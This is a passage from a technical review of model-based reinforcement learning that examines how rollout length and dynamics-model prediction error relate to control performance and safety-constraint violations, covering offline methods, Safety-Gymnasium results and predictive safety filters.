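Long rollouts can also help by limiting how much the agent overestimates actions that the data do not cover, a benefit that has little to do with better predictions. *ADM-v2* and most other offline methods use a reward penalty for this. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty and relies on long rollouts instead.

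A learning agent estimates the value of an action by adding up the rewards r̂ predicted over a rollout of H steps, then adding its current estimate Q of everything that follows:

r̂(1) + γ·r̂(2) + … + γ^(H−1)·r̂(H) + γ^H·Q.

The agent chooses actions with high estimated values, so its Q estimates for those actions tend to be too high. A rollout of H steps reduces the influence of these errors by multiplying the final Q estimate by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Longer rollouts replace errors in Q with errors in the model's predictions, so they help only as long as the model's errors are smaller.

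The NEUBAY algorithm trains an ensemble of dynamics models and draws one for each rollout. It stops a rollout when the models' disagreement about the next state passes a threshold, and it limits compounding errors with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Rollouts typically last 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods that use penalties or other forms of caution, and it beat the best previous results on seven.

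Ni and colleagues varied the stopping threshold to test the role of rollout length. Higher thresholds produced longer rollouts, lower value estimates on the recorded data and higher returns. Variants with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. The ablation did not vary the model's accuracy, and returns rose even though the added steps were more uncertain and, if anything, less reliable. It does not show how much of the performance depends on the accuracy gained from layer normalisation or on the size of the ensemble.

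The same mechanism might help an agent estimate future safety costs. An agent that prefers actions with low estimated cost will tend to underestimate cost, and longer rollouts would reduce the influence of that error too. But the objective of Ni and colleagues is poorly suited to hard limits. They illustrate it with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. Their agent tries the second, then keeps whichever pays more. This raises the average return when the second machine is better and wastes only a few plays when it is worse. However, if the untried option could break a safety limit, the agent would learn that only after breaking it.

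### Falls, speed and the missing cost signal

None of these benchmarks has a separate safety cost. The closest event to a violation is a fall, which ends the episode in Hopper and Walker2d, so the agent receives no further reward. A higher score can therefore reflect fewer falls or faster running. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early, so its scores lack even this indirect signal.

Lin and colleagues tested policies trained with ADM-v2 after changing the simulator's gravity by 10%. On Hopper's medium dataset, the score dropped from 108 to 61 with weaker gravity and to 59 with stronger gravity. Losses this large probably include many falls, which suggests that the policies' margin against falling may be narrow. The model had been accurate for the recorded environment, and the policy had learned to run fast in that environment.

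The uncertainty penalty is no substitute for a cost either, because it discourages the agent from entering states where the model is unreliable, whether or not they are dangerous. If a dataset contains many collisions, a model can predict a collision accurately and with little uncertainty, and the penalty will not deter the agent from causing one. Deterring it would require a cost in the objective or a constraint on the plan.

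## Models with equal prediction error and unequal control performance

In the offline experiments, models that led to better policies usually differed from the others in several ways, which made it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. A matched comparison instead tests models that have the same prediction error, using the same planner and tasks, to see whether the agents perform equally well. If they don't, prediction error alone cannot explain performance.

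Suppose a vehicle must stop at a line, and one model underpredicts every stopping point by 0.1 m while another overpredicts it by 0.1 m. Their squared errors are identical, but a planner that leaves no safety margin crosses the line at every stop with the first model and never with the second. A model with no error would also prevent the violations, so accuracy still matters. Comparing models with equal error can show that something besides the size of the error affects the outcome, but not that the size has no effect.

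Models with equal prediction error at one horizon can have different errors at another. In the earlier example of a state that grows by 2% per step, the models that predict growth of 1% and 3% have equal one-step errors but very different errors over 50 steps. If models matched only on one-step error perform differently, long-horizon error could therefore still explain the difference.

The result also depends on the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) splits an agent's failure rate into two parts. The model's part is the lowest failure rate any planner could reach within a fixed budget, using only the model's scores for candidate plans. The rest is search error. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time with one model and 10% with another, but the best possible planner would fail 10% of the time with either. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the search.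 Under this definition, model exploitation counts as search error if another planner could avoid it.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The model is trained to assign high likelihood to recorded next states, but the planner uses it to maximise reward, which played no part in the training.

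"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" examines 1,000 models for Cartpole and 2,400 for HalfCheetah, using the probabilistic models and planner of Chua and colleagues. It compares each model's one-step log-likelihood on a dataset with its average reward over ten trials. If likelihood determined reward, the correlation between them would be close to 1.

| Data used to compute the likelihood | Cartpole | HalfCheetah |
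|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Trajectories from the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, if treated as linear, accounts for only about 35% of the variation in reward. The weak results for the whole state space are the least surprising, since the agent never encounters many of those states. The 0.07 for HalfCheetah is harder to dismiss because it comes from expert trajectories, which cover the states where a good agent would spend its time. Lambert and colleagues link the pattern in that plot to a type of failure in early trials from which the agent could not recover.

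In a further test, they computed the likelihood on consecutive steps of a trajectory instead of on randomly mixed steps. The correlation barely changed on Cartpole (0.34 to 0.36). On HalfCheetah it rose from 0.49 to 0.63, but larger batches of mixed steps alone raised it to 0.54. (The paper gives this baseline as both 0.46 and 0.49.) The score was still the likelihood of each next state, so the improvement is not evidence about long rollouts.

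The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. On Cartpole, the reward of probabilistic models peaked and then declined, even though their validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the data. In the Control Suite study, however, reward rose as error fell within a run.

The paper's closest thing to a matched comparison is an attack on a trained Cartpole model that yielded a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. Lambert and colleagues searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, and they heavily penalized any loss of likelihood. With the altered model, the reward fell to 98 over five trials, although the likelihood was slightly better than before. The planned actions looked much like the original ones except for a peak at one time step.

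This experiment shows that a model can keep its one-step accuracy while the controller using it loses almost half its reward. The model came from a deliberate search, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one like it. The paper also does not report the altered model's multi-step error, so its rollouts may have become much worse.

Theory allows such gaps. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the difference between a policy's return in the model and in the real environment:

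√2·γ·R / (1−γ)² · ( √ε + 2√κ ).

Here R is the largest possible reward per step in absolute value, γ is the discount factor, ε is the model's average one-step error on the recorded behaviour, and κ is the largest difference between the new policy and the old one. Both ε and κ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical. With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible difference unless ε is below about 0.0002. Above that level, it places no useful limit on how differently two equally accurate models can perform.

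### Matching error at the planning horizon

One-step error may be the wrong thing to match, since a planner uses whole rollouts. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) matched models on five-step error and used a planner that also looked five steps ahead. They used LeWorldModel, which learns to turn camera images into latent states and to predict the next latent state from an action. Each model step covers five environment steps. The tasks were TwoRoom, PushT, Reacher (moving a jointed arm into a target position) and Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm).

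They left the trained model's weights alone and changed how strongly its predictions respond to actions. They first fitted a linear model to the predicted changes in the latent state. They then scaled the part of the action's effect that the linear model missed:

F′(z, a) = F(z, ā) + B·(a − ā) + β·[ G(z, a) − G(z, ā) ].

F is the original predicted change, z the latent state, a the candidate action and ā the average action in the planner's current samples. B is the action's linear effect, and G is everything in F that the linear model leaves out. At β = 1 the model is unchanged. Smaller values of β reduce the nonlinear differences between the predicted outcomes of different actions, and larger values increase them.

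Scaling also changes the prediction error, so Zhu and colleagues added a constant offset to the final predictions to match one model's five-step error to another's. They fitted the offset on 20 starting positions, accepted the match if the errors were within 10% on 30 others, and then measured success on all 50. Each cell below gives the success rate at the original scale, then at the altered scale.

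| Altered scale and model given the offset | TwoRoom | PushT | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.75, offset on the original | No match | 98% / 94% | 82% / 78% | 68% / 80% |
| β = 0.75, offset on the altered model | 90% / 96% | No match | 82% / 86% | 72% / 74% |
| β = 1.25, offset on the original | 90% / 86% | 94% / 94% | 88% / 74% | 72% / 74% |

The original scale did better in four comparisons, the altered scale did better in five, and they tied in one. Adding the offset to the β = 1.25 model produced no match on any task, because an offset can add any amount of error but can remove only the constant part.

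Zhu and colleagues conclude that average five-step error cannot explain the changes in success on its own. The table supports this only weakly, because each task has just one trained model and 50 starts. The largest gap, on Reacher, is 44 successes against 37. If the two runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, and the table contains ten comparisons. A test that paired the results by starting position might be more decisive, but the paper does not report one.

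The offset also affects planning, which complicates the match. It shifts every prediction equally, but the planner scores plans by squared distance to the goal, so the shift does not cancel when plans are compared. Min and colleagues show that it changes the score difference between two plans by twice the inner product of the shift and the difference between their predicted endpoints. On Reacher, an offset raised the original model's error by half, from 49.0 to 73.5, and success rose from 82% to 88%. On Cube, an offset left the error of the β = 0.75 model at 77.3, but success fell from 80% to 74%.

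The same study also contains evidence that accuracy matters. When Zhu and colleagues set β to zero, five-step error rose and success fell in all nine settings, which covered models trained with and without an extra penalty on all four tasks. This pattern is much more consistent than the one in the matched comparisons, but setting β to zero also removes information that the planner needs to distinguish between actions. The pattern did not hold with milder scaling. On Reacher, reducing β to 0.5 in the model trained without the penalty increased both the error and the success rate.

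The two gridworld models of Wang and colleagues described earlier provide firmer evidence. Their multi-step errors matched, but their success rates differed by 60 percentage points. Each rate was measured over 300 episodes, so chance cannot explain the gap.

### How error can fall without better choices

One explanation concerns the size of the predicted effects. Min and colleagues describe how the predicted differences between plans compare with the real ones using two numbers: g, the ratio of their sizes, and c, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The squared error in these differences, relative to their real size, is

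1 + g² − 2·g·c.

Suppose c = 0.6. A model that predicts differences of the right size (g = 1) has an error of 0.8, and a model that shrinks them all to 60% has an error of 0.64. Shrinking lowers the error by 20% but leaves the directions of the predictions unchanged, so it gives the planner no new information about which action is better. Training on squared error favors this shrinkage whenever the predicted directions are unreliable.

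Too much shrinkage can sharply reduce success rates. Zhu and colleagues' penalty makes successive changes in the latent state point in similar directions, and it generally brings predicted futures closer together. At the penalty's highest setting, success rose from 90% to 99% on TwoRoom but fell from 95% to 21% on PushT. They suggest that moderate shrinkage helps if it mostly removes differences unrelated to the goal, but that too much leaves the planner unable to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

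Raw errors in different latent spaces are not comparable. In an extreme case, Min and colleagues report that training LeWorldModel without the term that keeps its latent states spread out reduces its five-step error by four orders of magnitude but lowers success on every task. The network maps all images to nearly the same point, which makes prediction easy but leaves the latent states useless for planning.

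Scoring 300 candidate plans on their real outcomes instead of the predicted ones tests what perfect prediction would achieve. On Reacher, the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's scores and the true distance to the goal rose from 0.46 to 0.98, and on PushT it rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On Cube it stayed near zero, so the score was uninformative for those candidates and a more accurate dynamics model could not have ranked them better.

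### A ranking that failed at a distant goal

The experiments so far deliberately altered models. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, instead compared three ordinary checkpoints (saved versions) of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. One came from the model's creators, and Singh trained the other two. Singh measured each checkpoint's one-step prediction error, divided by the error of assuming that nothing moves. Each checkpoint was also tested on a near goal, the agent's recorded position 25 environment steps later, and a distant goal, its position 100 steps later.

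| One-step error | Frames of context | Near goal, 50 steps allowed | Distant goal, 50 steps allowed | Distant goal, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

At the near goal, success rose as one-step error fell, but with 50 episodes per cell, even the gap between 78% and 94% could be due to chance (p = 0.057). At the distant goal, the least accurate model was clearly the best. With 50 steps allowed, it solved 18 problems that the most accurate model failed, and failed only one that the most accurate model solved.

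Agents using the two more accurate models tended to travel too far. After 50 steps, they were on average 117 and 123 units from the distant goal, farther than an agent acting at random (111 units), while the agent using the least accurate model was 41 units away. Singh suggests, but did not test, that a more accurate model gives the planner sharper differences between plans, which lead it to choose near-maximal actions.

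Three checkpoints cannot establish that accuracy caused the failure. The two that overshot use three frames of context and the cautious one uses one, so context length could explain the result equally well. The cautious model also differs from Singh's other model in its learning rate and in how the training pipeline handled actions and images, and every training run used a single random seed. The distant goals are also unusual because they all come from recorded episodes that ran to the time limit, and the recorded policy had reached its own target in only 91 of those 6,056 episodes.

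The planner's horizon of 25 environment steps is another possible cause. It is just long enough to reach the near goal but covers only a quarter of the steps needed to reach the far one. For a distant goal, the planner can only choose the plan whose predicted endpoint is closest to the goal in the latent space, and predicting that endpoint more accurately does not ensure that the plan goes through the door. Singh did not compare the three models' errors over a full 25-step plan, so the result is evidence against ranking models by one-step error, but not against ranking them by multi-step error.

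In Singh's other tests, success varied even when prediction error changed little or not at all. On the same 50 episodes, the creators' checkpoint reached 84% of the near goals but only 8% when the goal was the recorded episode's own target, even with three times as many steps allowed. Recomputing another checkpoint's normalisation statistics changed its held-out loss by less than 2% but changed the outcome of seven of the 50 episodes. The largest gap that Zhu and colleagues found between the two models was also seven episodes.

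### Measuring error where the planner goes

Despite these results, prediction error might track performance well if researchers measured it on the trajectories the planner produces, or gave more weight to errors that affect decisions.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) supports the first idea. It studied models that predict the movements of other road users. The average distance between predicted and actual positions on recorded data did not correlate significantly with driving performance. The same measure, taken while the planner was driving in simulation, correlated strongly with performance for both planners tested. Lambert and colleagues saw a related pattern on Cartpole. When they trained models on data from the whole state space, the error on the agent's own trajectories began to rise before the reward dropped, so it could have served as a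 warning.

However, such correlations can arise partly because bad driving increases prediction error. An agent that drives badly gets into unusual situations, where its model predicts poorly. The measurement also requires running the agent, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find out whether the agent is safe to run.

*Not All Errors Matter*, the gridworld study, tests the second idea. Wang and colleagues describe the state with 12 variables, only six of which affect the best action, such as the positions of the agent and a key. To measure decision-relevant error, they average the squared error over ten steps, weighting each variable by how much the optimal value changes when only that variable changes. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for this measure and −0.25 for total error over the same ten steps.

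The design favours the new measure. The planner uses only the six relevant variables and is given the exact value of each state, and 48 of the 55 models differ only in how much random noise Wang and colleagues added to the predictions. They warn that the measure can misrank models whose errors have different structures, such as a constant bias in one and random noise in another. It can also miss errors on rare but critical events. They report a negative result for weights estimated from a learned model, which is how a practitioner would have to estimate them.

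Other methods build the weighting into training. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes value-aware learning, in which the loss compares the values of the predicted and real states instead of the states themselves. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes a variant that scales the prediction loss by how steeply the value changes near the state, and proposes applying the same scaling to a multi-step loss. Both approaches depend on a value estimate that may be wrong.

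Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that gives less weight to data far from an optimal Cartpole trajectory, which must be known in advance. It improved performance when data were scarce but made results more variable with larger datasets. Performance fell if the training data lay too close to the optimal trajectory, because the model had not been trained on the small deviations that occur in practice. The 72 training runs by Min and colleagues brought no clear gain in closed-loop evaluation. Together, these results suggest that a metric can predict performance better without being a good training target.

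Few benchmarks could settle whether lower prediction error leads to better control. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and predictive models. Of these, 43 score predictions without acting on them, 113 score task success, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the outcome.

### Success rate is not safety cost

The matched comparisons measured reward or success at reaching a goal, not constraint violations. An agent can reach its goal by driving through a hazard, or stop short of it without breaking any limit. In Singh's experiment, the accurate models overshot the goal, which would be dangerous if a hazard lay beyond it. The cautious model reached the goal more often, so it might also cross a hazard between the start and the goal more often.

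The gridworld study comes closest to a safety test. In its second task, colour, which was irrelevant in the first task, determines which of two goals is correct. Entering the wrong goal counts as a hazard and ends the episode. Errors in predicting colour now matter, and the ranking of the models reverses even though their total errors are the same.

Results from a driving benchmark also suggest that a score should include the safety outcome directly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared driving systems by the distance between their planned paths and recorded ones. This distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which was not significant (p = 0.43). A different score, computed by briefly simulating each planned path and checking it for collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. These systems plan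 paths and are not dynamics models, and the driving score combines safety with progress, so the results apply here only by analogy.

Weighting errors by reward can make a model less safe. In Safety Gym, entering a hazard circle does not reduce the agent's reward, so a value-aware loss based on reward alone need not penalise a model that places the robot just outside the circle when it is actually inside. To penalise that mistake, the loss would have to weight errors by expected future safety cost, or by distance to the limit, instead of expected reward.

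## Safety-Gymnasium: rollout length, model accuracy and cost

The most direct test of whether long-horizon accuracy reduces violations would be to train one-step and multi-step versions of the same model, keep the ensemble and planner fixed, and compare episode cost. Twelve searches of arXiv found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety notes that the studies of rollout error it covers report performance and do not directly measure distant hazards.

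### Experiments that come close

*Progress-JEPA* (2026) has nearly the right design but measures success instead of cost. It trained models for PushT with and without a rollout loss, and with and without a second loss, for the same number of passes through the same data. Each of the four combinations had three training runs, and every model attempted the same 200 goals with three planning seeds. Using the same design on a task with hazards would test the question directly.

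*Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) compared controllers that planned 20 steps ahead for an oscillator with two stable resting points. Those with direct multi-step models gradually stabilised the oscillator, while the one with a single-step model kept driving it from one resting point to the other. Such swings could easily break a safety limit on the oscillator's state, but the experiment limited only the control inputs. The controller chooses those itself, so model error could not cause a violation.

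*SAFER* (2026) counts violations in simulated driving. One of its comparisons tests online adaptation rather than the loss horizon. The planner stayed the same, and only the dynamics model adapted to new data during driving. Collisions with vehicles fell from 28.3 to 22.7 per 100 km, and red-light violations fell from 4.3 to 1.0. Collisions with pedestrians did not fall (12.7 before, 14.7 after) until the system adapted more than its dynamics, which brought them down to 8.8. The collision predictor recognised collisions with pedestrians less often than those with vehicles, so better dynamics alone may not have been enough to reduce them.

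In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained a latent model on Safety-Gymnasium with a multi-step loss. Their agent averaged 1.5 unsafe steps per episode on PointGoal1, compared with 52.3 for TD-MPC2, the method they built on, which ignores safety. TD-MPC2 also uses a multi-step loss, so the loss horizon cannot explain the difference. Latyshev and colleagues did not train a one-step version.

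*SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes the remaining costs of Safe SLAC, an earlier model-based agent, to the inaccuracy of its model. Comparing the two agents does not test this explanation, because they also differ in how they choose actions.

### States from which a violation is unavoidable

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed relevant evidence on cost. It varies rollout length rather than the training loss, using PROCO, a method for learning from data with few or no violations.

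Such data are common where people step in before an accident. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at up to 1 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop. If an operator intervenes when the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, the dataset contains only safe states, but from the last of them the robot could not have avoided a collision on its own. Xue and colleagues call such states infeasible. An agent that learns only from the recorded costs cannot distinguish them from truly safe states.

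PROCO uses a dynamics model to continue the recorded trajectories past the point where they stopped:

1. A large language model turns a written description of the safety limit into a cost function, with instructions to be stricter than the description. It revises the function, up to ten times, with the aim of flagging all of 100 known unsafe samples and 10 to 30% of the safe data.
2. PROCO trains seven dynamics models on the recorded transitions and keeps the five with the lowest held-out error.
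3. The current policy, with some random noise added to its actions, acts in these models from recorded states. PROCO keeps only the rollouts that contain a predicted violation. It counts a step as unsafe if any of the five models predicts an unsafe next state.
4. It uses the recorded and synthetic data to estimate which states are infeasible.
5. It trains the policy on the recorded data alone, using these estimates as the safety signal.

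In the fourth step, PROCO gives each state and action a value

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), V(s′) },

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. The function h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. V(s′) is the lowest value of Q over all actions available in s′, so it assumes that the agent does its best to stay safe. If Q is positive for every action, the method treats the state as infeasible. For synthetic transitions, PROCO takes the highest V among the next states that the models predict.

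Suppose the models predict that the robot will hit the wall one step after the recording ends. This raises the value of the last recorded state. If no other action there looks safe, the value of the previous state also increases, and so on back to a state where the robot still had room to brake.

### How model error enters the bound

Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the value that PROCO assigns in an infeasible state:

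Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ^t)·h_min + γ^t·E[ h(s(t)) ] − γ^t·t·K·δ.

Here t is the step at which the expected violation is greatest, and h_min is the value of h in safe states. δ is an upper bound on the model's error per step, and K is the most that the expected violation can change per unit of total variation distance between two state distributions. If the right-hand side is positive, PROCO is guaranteed to identify the state as infeasible.

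The number of steps matters because errors add up over the rollout, which gives the product t·δ, and because discounting gives less weight to later violations. Xue and colleagues define δ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the t·K·δ term is valid only if δ is a total variation distance. For two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.02 but the distance is 0.1.

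In a constructed example, let h be 1 in unsafe states and −1 in safe ones, which makes K equal to 2. With γ = 0.99 and a violation that is certain after t steps, the bound takes these values:

| Steps to the violation | δ = 0 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.31 | −1.00 |

With an error of 0.05 per step, the bound no longer guarantees that PROCO will detect a state ten steps before a violation, although it still might. PROCO therefore uses a strict cost function. In one task, the robot must stay 0.3 m away from hazards, but the final cost function flagged everything within 0.45 m. With this 0.15 m safety margin, a rollout reaches a predicted violation sooner and accumulates less error.

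The bound covers only dangers that PROCO might miss. It does not limit false alarms, which make the agent needlessly cautious.

### Rollouts of one, two and five steps

According to the appendix, the default rollout length H is 1 and the number of rollout epochs E is 10. E is the number of times PROCO repeats its batch of rollouts in each round, not the ensemble size, which was the same throughout. A default rollout is therefore a single prediction from a recorded state, so errors cannot compound. PROCO looks further ahead by passing warnings back along the recorded trajectories.

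The tests used 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks: 12 navigation tasks with the Point or Car robot, and five velocity tasks, in which a robot runs or swims under a speed limit. Each result is an average over three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. Xue and colleagues divide episode cost by 10 and count a normalised cost of 1 or less as safe, so a policy with ten unsafe steps per episode counts as safe even though their formal objective allows no violations.

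One experiment added PROCO to FISOR, an existing offline method designed for hard limits. When trained on data without violations, FISOR alone had an average normalised cost of 10.70 and was safe on none of the tasks. Adding PROCO with its default settings reduced the average cost to 0.60 and made FISOR safe on 15 tasks. The average return also fell from 0.50 to 0.14, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. Part of the improvement in safety may therefore come from agents that do very little.

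The next table gives the average normalised cost for each group of tasks. The last column shows the results when PROCO applied its strict cost function to the recorded data but used no dynamics model.

| Tasks | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button (4 tasks) | 1.38 | 1.01 | 10.54 | 2.91 |
| Goal (4) | 0.47 | 1.90 | 5.89 | 1.13 |
| Push (4) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.94 |
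| Velocity (5) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| All 17 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 4.41 | 1.27 |
| Number of safe tasks | 15 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

Increasing the rollout length from one step to five raised the cost on all 12 navigation tasks. On PointButton1 it rose from 1.15 to 10.36, or from about 12 unsafe steps per episode to 104. Some of the other increases are uncertain. For example, the cost on CarButton1 rose from 0.60 to 6.75, but with a standard deviation of 8.33 across the three seeds. The fact that the cost rose on every task is stronger evidence than the size of any single increase.

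Costs on the five velocity tasks changed little between one-step and five-step rollouts, and all five tasks remained safe. The largest change was on Hopper, where the cost rose from 0.07 to 0.47. On Walker2d, it fell from 0.58 to 0.43.

With two-step rollouts, the cost rose on eight navigation tasks and fell on four, including PointButton1, where it halved to 0.57. The average return over all tasks also halved, from 0.14 to 0.07, so the lower costs may again reflect less active agents.

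### When the model did more harm than good

With five-step rollouts, PROCO's cost was higher on every navigation task than without a model, although the difference on PointPush1 was negligible (1.04 versus 1.03). One-step rollouts from the same models lowered the average cost in all four groups.

This is surprising because, according to another theorem in the paper, adding PROCO cannot make a method underestimate danger, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. As the theorem would suggest, PROCO with five-step rollouts had lower costs than FISOR alone on all 17 tasks. But the proof shows that the added rollouts can only raise estimates of danger or leave them positive. By that reasoning, the rollouts should not have made PROCO less safe than the version with the strict cost function and no model.

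One possible reason is that the proof treats the value of each state separately, whereas a neural network fits them all together, so errors at predicted states can spread to recorded ones. Another is that longer rollouts include more steps that the models label safe. At length 1, PROCO keeps only predicted violations, but at length 5, a rollout with one predicted violation can contain four steps labelled safe. If some of those labels are wrong, PROCO may learn that dangerous states are harmless.

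The strict cost function affected average cost at least as much as the dynamics model did. When Xue and colleagues left out the instruction to be stricter than the written limit, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51. When they removed the dynamics model, it rose to 1.27.

### Does model accuracy explain the split?

Xue and colleagues describe the models for the velocity tasks as relatively accurate and those for navigation as harder to learn, and they recommend short rollouts when accuracy is low. This is consistent with the results and with their bound. But they report no prediction error for any task, in the main text or the appendices, even though PROCO computes held-out errors to select its five best models.

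There is little evidence for the suggestion that longer rollouts can improve safety if the model is accurate enough. The average cost on the velocity tasks fell from 0.15 to 0.08 with two-step rollouts but was 0.18 with five-step rollouts.

The effect of rollout length within each navigation task is better supported, because the data, model training and ensemble stayed the same. The extra synthetic data from longer rollouts is unlikely to explain their higher costs, because increasing the number of rollout epochs from 2 to 5 to 10 lowered the average cost from 0.77 to 0.70 to 0.60.

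Rollout length can affect the value estimates even if the model is perfect. Ni and colleagues describe how short rollouts often end in states whose values the agent has never trained directly, which can make its estimates too optimistic. Longer rollouts would reduce this problem, so it cannot explain why costs rose, but the reduction could have hidden some of the harm from model error.

The comparison between groups of tasks is weaker, because nobody assigned accurate models to some tasks and inaccurate ones to others. The groups differ in several other ways:

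- The speed limit depends on the robot's own velocity, which the agent observes almost directly. The navigation limits depend on obstacles, which it detects through distance readings in 16 directions.
- Xue and colleagues used a different setting for value learning in each group (0.95 for velocity and 0.9 for navigation).
- On three of the five velocity tasks, the cost was zero even without a dynamics model, so the strict cost function alone was enough to keep the agent safe.

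Model accuracy does not clearly explain the differences among the navigation tasks either. The cost at five steps was 2.12 on the Push tasks and 5.89 on the Goal tasks. Both use the same two robots, but Push adds a box whose movement the model must predict, which could make long rollouts less reliable. Without the prediction errors, it is impossible to say whether the lower cost on Push contradicts the explanation or whether the Push models were more accurate.

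*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) shows how the missing analysis could be done. It plots rollout error and performance together for different rollout lengths, using models that predict the result of several actions at once. Among models that took 1, 5 or 10 actions at a time, those that took more had smaller errors and better performance, most clearly in rollouts of 50 and 100 steps. Models that took 25 actions at a time had even smaller errors but performed no better, because such long chunks make the policy and its value estimates harder to learn. These results cover task performance, not safety costs.

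Accuracy may also matter only up to a point. *Closing the Loop* (2025) tested different predictors of other road users' movements with the same driving planners. With one planner, driving remained robust up to an average position error of 1.3 m, and the predictor that ranked fifth for accuracy gave the best driving results. If PROCO behaves similarly, the velocity models could already be accurate enough for five-step rollouts, in which case improving them would not reduce violations further.

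An experiment could separate accuracy from the other differences by training models of varying accuracy on a single navigation task, for example with one-step and multi-step losses, and repeating the five-step test with each. That would measure the effect of accuracy on synthetic training data. A safety filter looks ahead while the agent acts, so its horizon also determines how early a warning comes.

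## Safety filters: ensemble size, prior knowledge and horizon

PROCO used its dynamics models only in training, whereas a predictive safety filter uses a model while the agent acts. The policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for a plan that starts with this action and stays within the limits. If it finds none, it substitutes the closest action that starts a plan within the limits. The policy can be of any kind, including one trained without regard to safety.

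### How the filter chooses an action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe the basic design. Let a be the proposed action and u(0), …, u(N−1) a plan of N actions. At every step the filter solves

minimise ‖ a − u(0) ‖

subject to two conditions: all predicted states and actions stay within their limits, and the last predicted state lies in a safe set, where a backup controller can take over, as in the planner of Koller and colleagues. Without the second condition, a plan could stay legal for N steps and end just in front of a wall at full speed. The agent carries out only u(0).

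If the filter finds no plan, it tries a horizon one step shorter, because the rest of the previous plan still leads to the safe set. This procedure never breaks a limit when the model is perfect, but an imperfect model also requires constraint tightening, as in the linear designs.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. With the filter, the policy learned the task in eight episodes without a violation, but it broke the limits when it acted without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model became more accurate. Since there were no violations to begin with, better accuracy could only give the policy more freedom. The policy was also learning during these episodes, which may explain part of the drop in interventions.

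A filter's intervention rate can change even if the model does not. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a filter for a robot arm accepted 4.4% of the policy's proposals under a strict test of control cost and 97.1% under a more tolerant one. The learned policies broke a limit in 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes without the filter, depending on the test, and had no violations with it in the nominal evaluation.

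### One tube per network

Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built a filter called X-MPSC around an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and a variance for each state variable. To check a plan, the filter does the following for every network separately:

1. It starts with an ellipsoid of size zero at the observed state.
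2. It moves the centre of the ellipsoid to the network's predicted next state.
3. It reshapes the ellipsoid using a linear approximation of the network's dynamics, then enlarges it by the predicted variance.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to the planning horizon, which produces a tube of ellipsoids.

The filter accepts the plan only if every network's tube stays within the limits and ends in the safe set. A feedback controller steers the real system back towards the planned path, which keeps the tubes from growing too fast.

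If the filter finds no acceptable plan, it continues with the previous one. After N failures in a row, it replaces the hard limits with large penalties, so it can return an action even if the predicted path breaks a limit. The filter failed to find a plan on 0 to 2% of steps, depending on the settings and the random seed, but on about 39% in the worst case on one task.

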